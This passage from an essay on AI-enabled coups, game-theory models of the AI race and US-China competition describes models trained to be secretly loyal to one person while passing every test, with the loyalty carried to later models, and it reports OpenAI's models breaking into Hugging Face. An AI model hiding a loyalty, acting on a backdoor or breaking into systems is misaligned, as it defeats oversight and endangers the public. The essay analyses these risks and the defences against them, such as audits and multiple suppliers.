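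In another scenario, someone senior at an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in every test. The government buys the model and installs it in its agencies and weapons. Because developers use existing models to help build new ones, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. The AI might act on it only once it controlled enough military equipment for a coup to succeed.

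The remaining route is exclusive access, in which executives or officials keep a superhuman system to themselves and use it for cyberattacks, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. They don't need to control the army at the start, because the system can help them gain influence step by step until they can take full control.

These routes can combine, since a president has legal authority over the armed forces and a company may have the AI he needs. Replacing an army with obedient machines would require far better robots and autonomous weapons than any country has, and would take years in public view. Exclusive access doesn't require those machines or a long public buildup, and companies already keep their strongest models private for a time. Secret loyalty is hard to assess because the evidence would be hidden. The government's fear that Anthropic might "poison" a future version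 of Claude to harm the Pentagon involves the same technical problem.

The paper recommends that AI companies adopt rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and enforce those rules on their own executives. It also recommends that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most powerful capabilities with several parties, so that no faction has exclusive access. It calls on governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading laboratories more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

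The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, although it made the change after a quarrel and not to prevent coups. Its insistence on "any lawful use" fits the proposals less well. Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but a commander might see a model that does the same as giving another supplier a veto. Someone also has to decide in advance which orders the model should treat as unlawful, and a mistaken refusal in battle could get people killed. The case for building in refusals is still strong for uses like suppressing protests or guarding a parliament, where a delay does less harm and obedience is most dangerous.

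### One Western project or several

A government that wanted to win the race might merge the leading Western developers into a single project under its direction. A congressional commission drew more attention to this idea in 2024 when it called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but it calls its analysis a rough note and says the answer is very uncertain.

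The most obvious benefit is that American companies would stop racing one another. But teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could also restrain a race between separate companies. Competition also gives companies incentives to look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research, and a monopoly would lose those incentives.

A merger might also lengthen the lead over China by pooling the West's chips. A longer lead would be valuable mainly because it would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to tell voters that it would pause while ahead.

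Supporters of a single project expect it to be more secure because it would have fewer systems to protect and the government's best defenses. But a project containing everything would attract stronger and earlier attacks, and if it grew big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve protection of the weights more against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to try.

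The chief objection to a single dominant project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would not have to sell its best systems to anyone, and few people outside it would have the expertise to discover a secret loyalty in them. It would also be much closer to a single president. Congress could write checks and balances into its charter, but the project would sell good products only as long as that policy lasted, whereas competing companies have to sell them to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring* presents only the case against a single dominant project, but it acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

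Training costs push toward fewer AGI developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI cost $100 billion to build and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit. This weakens the argument that a merger is inevitable and should therefore be designed well. Compromises are also possible. A central project could train the underlying models and test their safety, then pass models close to its best to private companies to adapt and sell. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable.

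The events of 2026 support Forethought's view that governments can get deeply involved without a merger. Washington gained early access to new models and stopped the sale of two of them while every company stayed independent. But the Pentagon found another supplier within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so separate companies do little to limit a government that can turn to a competitor when one refuses.

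## Why rivals race: the game-theory models

Merging the competitors would end a race because no rivals would remain. Whether rivals could stop without merging depends on why they race even though many of those involved say they would prefer that everyone slowed down. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations, which differ mainly in how the risk of catastrophe affects a state's decision.

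### Three games from one set of payoffs

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 10. If both hold back, each gets 60. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the same two states can face quite different problems depending on how dangerous racing is.

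| A's average payoff | 10% risk if anyone races | 50% risk if anyone races | 10% risk if one races, 85% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 49.5 | 27.5 | 8.25 |
| A holds back, B races | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Name of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 90 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 49.5 instead of 9 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 49.5 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the frightened states faced in the auction model. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects who can each gain by betraying the other. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each state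 would gain by breaking it.

At a 50% risk of catastrophe, A no longer wants to race alone. If B holds back, A gets 60 by also holding back and only 50 by racing. But if B races, A still does better by racing, getting 27.5 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Restraint therefore holds if each side trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 69% likely to do so. If the risk of catastrophe rises to 70%, that threshold falls to 31%.

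The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt at a 40% risk of catastrophe, where racing alone is worth 60, the same as mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule that this threshold equals the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured against mutual restraint. Here the gain is 40 and the loss is 60, so the threshold is 40/(40 + 60). If the loss were nine times the gain, the threshold would be only 10%. The payoff for losing the race doesn't affect the threshold. A state that dreads losing needs more trust in its rival before it holds back, but that dread can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

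Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that the race is a problem of trust. Governments might race because they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if they are right, racing raises the risk of a great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so they have a strong reason to prefer joint restraint.

The table assumes that a lone racer always wins. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead gives a cautious country a chance *x* of beating a racing rival. If developing AGI first is worth *A* and second is worth *B*, a country that speeds up while its rival stays cautious gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. It also exposes both countries to a danger with an expected loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c* and a stag hunt if it doesn't.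 If *A* is 100, *B* is 10 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 27. If *x* is 45%, because cutting corners saves little time, the gain is only 4.5 and a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable.

The game becomes Chicken when a second racer makes the race far more dangerous, perhaps because two close rivals can't take their time as a lone leader can. The name comes from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the last column of the table, A prefers to race if B holds back, but if B races, A gets 9 by holding back and 8.25 by racing. In the stable outcomes, therefore, one state races and the other holds back. This gives each state a reason to commit to racing first, for example by announcing a huge program that it can't easily cancel.

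But giving way gains A only 0.75, because losing is almost as bad as catastrophe. If neither state can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each races about 98% of the time. If losing were worth 40 instead of 10, that would fall to 54%, because a state is much more likely to give way when it expects defeat to be tolerable.

### More rivals, more hostility, more knowledge

In reality a developer can also take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes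 a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. Who wins depends mostly on ability when µ is large and on recklessness when µ is small.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The downside is a more dangerous AI, which matters only if the team wins, a chance of 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More enmity lowers safety because losing is worse. More rivals lower it because each team is less likely to win, so the danger of its own AI is less likely to matter.

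If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the most risk because they have little hope of winning otherwise.

If the teams have full information, safety depends on the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to *s* − Δ to draw level. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up the chase only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the highest safety level at which the runner-up gives up is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

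The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these models, surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead.

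The results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. At a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. When both µ and enmity are low, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues are more confident about the benefits of reducing enmity, which lowers the risk in every version of their model.

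### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model's structure, with two states, but adds a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where e ≈ 2.718. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

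More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises the chance of victory more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* passes about 6, the level at which a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

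It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes successive AI models fairly well. They expect lower decisiveness after a sudden breakthrough that makes existing expertise less valuable. In 2023 they also warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast now looks less plausible.

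Their historical examples are suggestive but don't really test the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages," and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Americans rushed to catch up, as the model predicts for a state that privately thinks it is behind. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Yet by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000, which fear of being behind can't explain. The Sputnik launch of October 1957 fits the model better, because it showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race, and the Americans launched their own satellite within four months.

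The early atomic bomb program illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the Americans knew roughly what they had to build, they became more secretive and spent far more. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere.

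Two extensions matter for AI. In the first, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, and both states invest less in safety because neither can protect itself through caution alone. In the second, autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and a democracy invests less in safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

The effect of hostility also depends on how far behind the follower is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A wide lead therefore offers some protection against a moderately hostile rival, but not necessarily against a very hostile one.

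A safety warning meant to slow everyone down can make a rival speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that publishes proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability. Such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor concludes that the laboratory has probably reached a milestone worth catching up to. The competitor also learns that rushing is more dangerous than it thought. It speeds up if the evidence of progress affects its decision more than the evidence of danger.

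### Racing toward an expected loss

In all these models a large enough danger eventually discourages somebody. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In his model, which he first circulated in December 2025, two states are close to deploying AGI, and whichever does so first becomes the leader. The system is worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states lose *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the benefits, which Tan expects to be about zero. The payoffs are:

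- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose the system is worth 60, costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. The leader's expected loss is 30 and the follower's is 50. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

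With these losses and odds, a state wants to deploy before its rival once the system is worth more than 20, but deployment brings a net gain only above 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region." If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 1,020 but the lower limit would stay at 20, so neither state would be more reluctant to go first. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the system was worth 220.

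Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state can expect to survive if it doesn't strike first, so it has more reason to hold back as war becomes more destructive. Deciding not to deploy AGI still leaves a state exposed to its rival's AGI.

The race gets worse if each state believes it is the more careful one. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and B's has only a 40% chance. A then believes that going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which in the example is enough to offset the cost of deployment. A would therefore deploy even a system that was otherwise worth nothing to it. B may likewise believe that its own system is the safer one. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium." It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI could be the most eager to build it first.

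Sharing the benefits weakens the motive to go first. In the example, if the follower received about 45% of them, states would wait for the planner's threshold of 220. Tan also proposes that a developer post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To reach the planner's threshold, the sum would have to be twice one state's loss from a catastrophe. He admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, although a smaller sum would still help.

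### When self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest if the potential catastrophe is damaging enough. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but readers can check the reasoning.

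Each state either races or pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be much greater than 1. As in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck affects who wins, and racing against a pausing rival improves a state's odds of winning.

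For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of a safe win. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each does better to pause even if the other races. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, as does doubling the technological uncertainty.

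When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races, an outcome the paper calls "subversion." Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The follower accepts the danger and races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This result seriously weakens the hope that a comfortable American lead would make the contest safe.

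### Where the two papers disagree

Tan's states can only lead or follow. Roussel and colleagues let both states pause, and mutual pausing avoids the catastrophe, so how bad the catastrophe would be affects the decision. In terms of the payoff table at the start, Tan compares only the two rows in which B races. In the first two columns of those rows, A gets 55 from racing and 10 from holding back, each multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so racing is 5.5 times as good unless catastrophe is certain. The comparison leaves out the row in which both hold back, where A gets 60.

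Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Tan says his game begins when the race is already under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating. In a stag hunt, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, so his result and the moratorium can both be equilibria of the same game.

Above 8.9, however, the papers do conflict, because Roussel and his co-authors conclude that a state should pause even if its rival races. In their model, a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. In Tan's model, holding back does not reduce the danger, because he assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of safety.

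This assumption is reasonable if the rival has a finished system and is about to switch it on, but much less convincing a year earlier. In Tan's own formula, AGI is safer the longer developers work on safety, and a rival that feels less pressure may take longer. If a second racer adds to the danger, as in the last column of the payoff table, the losses no longer cancel and a frightened state has a reason to give way.

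A weakness of the moratorium model is that one state still ends up with a safe superintelligence even when both pause. This outcome fits slow and careful development better than a ban, and it means a state gives up less by pausing than it would under a real moratorium of uncertain length.

The papers also differ on the effect of a frightening accident. Roussel and his colleagues expect rising fear of catastrophe to make a pause more likely. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little unless it leads governments to share the benefits or penalize unsafe deployment. If each state trusts only itself, Tan expects it to speed up the race. The moratorium model seems a better guide to decisions that governments make well in advance, while Tan's model seems better for decisions in the final weeks. If so, restraint would be easiest to arrange before either side is close to AGI.

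### What the models leave out

Most of these models allow each side a single decision, but real rivals watch each other for years and can respond to each other's moves. Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Both countries stay cautious under the threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better in the meantime by staying cautious than by both speeding up. The second condition is doubtful for companies that earn money by releasing better models first, but more plausible for governments that would otherwise spend heavily just to keep up with each other. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country for speeding up.

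In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and more likely as the gap widens. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. Both firms then prefer the slower pace once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

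Firms that prefer pacing may still fail to achieve it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium given the firms' current positions. At middling risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research and greater patience among firms favor pacing. Pausing helps less once the technology is far ahead of safety, because the existing systems remain dangerous, and in that case two tied firms may keep racing.

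Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint. Openness therefore looks much more useful with an agreement than without one, which is one reason verification matters. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

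Treating each country as one player is a bigger simplification. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but several firms in each country may be racing one another whatever their governments want. In the stag hunt above, a state needed to be 69% sure that its rival would hold back. If it had four independent rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four would do so would be only 66%, so a level of trust that is more than enough with one rival may not be enough with four.

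Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that an American president also has to win elections, and that short-term political interests may conflict with the country's long-term ones. A president who holds back can be blamed at once for losing ground to China, but gets little credit for avoiding a catastrophe. Leaders may also have private stakes. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that superintelligence might save an aging leader from dying of old age, which could make a gamble attractive to that leader even if it was bad for the country.

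Some evidence suggests that competition itself makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' general appetite for risk did little to explain who chose unsafe development. Their early unsafe choices and reactions to rivals mattered more. This supports the basic idea behind the models, though participants in an experiment don't face a real catastrophe.

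Most of the models also assume that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose A thinks racing carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and B thinks it carries 10%. A sees a stag hunt and would prefer to hold back if B did, but B sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever A does. Once A understands this, it races too, because it estimates that racing when B races is worth 27.5 and holding back is worth 5. The less worried state therefore decides the outcome for both, so persuading A that the risk is 90% would change nothing, while persuading B that it is above 40% could make restraint possible, provided that A knew B had changed its mind.

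## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

In models of a race, both sides want the same prize. American officials and AI companies often describe the United States and China this way, but several people who study Chinese policy disagree. A country may fall behind if it underestimates its rival, but it may also start a race by wrongly believing that it is already in one.

People use the word "race" for almost any competition. In the strict sense, two countries are racing to AGI only if they meet three conditions:

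- **Same goal:** both are trying to build AGI, not just useful AI products.
- **Urgency:** each believes that it matters greatly who gets there first.
- **Reaction:** each goes faster because of the other.

Whether diplomacy could help depends on whether the United States and China are building AI faster in reaction to each other. If each country would build just as fast without a rival, reassuring it about the other would not slow it down.

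The leading American companies appear to meet all three conditions among themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between these companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. It is harder to say whether the two governments meet the conditions.

### What Washington is trying to win

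In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. But the government did not create such a program.

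Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings. That is more than twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was around $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The companies expect to earn the money back from customers, so much of this spending would probably go ahead even if China had no AI industry.

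Joe Biden's administration came closest to treating competition with China as a race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea spread among officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it lasting dominance. The administration tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips.

Donald Trump's administration still described AI as a race but changed the goal. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." David Sacks, as White House AI czar, said that winning would mean 80% of the world using American technology. That is a contest for market share, which can go on for decades with no clear end. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American leaders have therefore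 felt an urgent need to win for years without agreeing on what winning means.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, whose research the Transformer article draws on, trace part of this urgency to lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive later bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War."

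Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict chip sales to China, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Their use of the race to support both policies is weak evidence of what China is doing. But a threat can be real even if companies profit from it, and some of the people who warn about China are sincere. Dario Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991," in which the United States and its allies would keep the kind of dominance they had after the Soviet collapse. In 2017, he was more worried about racing itself and warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes."

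RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy is based on the view that nobody yet knows whether racing is wise. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND identifies five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one actor can gain a decisive lead, and whether controls on technology can suppress a rival's program. RAND would therefore keep options open by spending money now on safety research, ways to see what AI systems at home and abroad can do, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. It compares this approach with seven alternatives, only some of which involve racing.

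| Alternative | What the United States would do | Would it be racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other programs | Yes |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and fast progress to produce safety along the way | Only if rivalry sets the pace |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases and the ability to recover from accidents | Not necessarily |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China | No |
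| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | No |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programs | No |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI, as a last resort | No |

Clark thinks current American policy looks most like acceleration, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes or seatbelts. As an Anthropic executive, he is helping to develop advanced AI himself, but the comparison fits the Action Plan's emphasis on removing regulations. RAND's approach also has a weakness, because China may not be able to tell whether the United States is keeping its options open or preparing for dominance.

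### What China is trying to build

China wants to lead in AI, and its 2017 plan to become a world leader by 2030 was what first alarmed Washington. Its later plans say little about AGI. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, the main blueprint for its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It sets targets for adoption instead, including 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" toward it.

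Chinese companies have also put much of their effort into goals other than AGI. Brookings describes them as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as phones, cars and robots. Some executives do talk about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, but Chinese companies have much less money to pursue it than American ones. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

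Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI." An official who endorses it may mean a tool useful in many industries rather than a machine that outthinks people.

A government that wanted AGI urgently might keep quiet about it, so public plans are weak evidence. But even a secret program on the American scale would need a huge number of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are stronger evidence that it isn't racing. It limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers when the United States relaxed its ban on selling the chip to China. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have bought every H200 it could get. Limiting imports makes more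 sense for a government that expects a long contest and doesn't trust its rival to keep supplying it.

A country can head toward AGI without making it an official goal. Chinese companies compete to build the strongest general models, the kind of system American companies expect to turn into AGI. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), by the Chinese commentator Zhou Li, describes all the major powers as competing for the commanding heights of future development and praises Chinese models for narrowing the gap with American ones.

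CNAS finds that AGI is also moving up Beijing's list of priorities, although it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea." He has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before most of these developments, so their conclusion is now less secure.

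### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In the essay, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

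The essay followed earlier concern in China about losing control of AI. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), which treats loss of control as a real risk and blames lax American policy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers in Beijing had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

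However, Qing does not propose slowing down. Much of the essay is about poorer countries' lack of access to AI, and Qing blames unnamed countries for destroying trust with repeated rounds of export controls. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System"), calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It suggests starting with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust.

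Readers disagree over whether the essay signals a change of policy or only the journal's own view. Either way, it shows that Chinese officials can discuss an AI catastrophe openly, which makes it harder to argue that China would never take the danger seriously. But fear of losing control doesn't rule out racing, since many American executives who share that fear are racing anyway.

### Five races instead of one

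Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND think the argument about AGI is too narrow. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they describe five races, though not all are races in the strict sense, and warn that the United States could win the race to the frontier but lose the larger contest.

| Race | Where the two countries stand, according to Kahl and Mitre | Is it a race in the strict sense? |
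|---|---|---|
| To innovate, up to AGI | The US has a fragile lead of months | Only partly, since Beijing shows little urgency about AGI |
| To use AI in defense and intelligence | The US is slow to adopt its own companies' models, and China can move commercial technology into its military faster | Yes, because one side's advantage endangers the other |
| To use AI throughout the economy | The US leads in software and China in manufacturing | Barely, because both can get richer |
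| To supply AI to the rest of the world | The US concentrates on wealthy partners, while China offers "good enough" systems to poorer countries | Yes, because they want many of the same customers |
| To the bottom on safety | Both are tempted to cut corners | No, this is a result of racing and not a prize |

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, disputes part of the military comparison. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian firms with few or no links to the armed forces. His claim and Kahl and Mitre's may both be true, since theirs is about what the Chinese state could require of these companies.

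The distinction between the races affects policy. If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, an American crash program to build AGI would be a response to something China isn't doing. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes a similar objection, comparing the current strategy to the atomic bomb project of the 1940s. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to keep competing in the first four contests, but they also want the two governments to share information about AI accidents and safety methods to avoid the race to the bottom.

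### How fear can start a race

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbors into arming, which leaves it less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, because the same hacking skills serve both purposes and a data center looks the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or weapons.

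The American rush to close a "missile gap" that didn't exist shows how a false belief can produce an arms buildup. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but it turned out to have four. By the time satellite photographs showed this, John F. Kennedy had won the presidency after promising to close the gap. The American buildup went ahead anyway. The Soviet Union, now behind, built even more missiles, and by about 1970 it had overtaken the United States.

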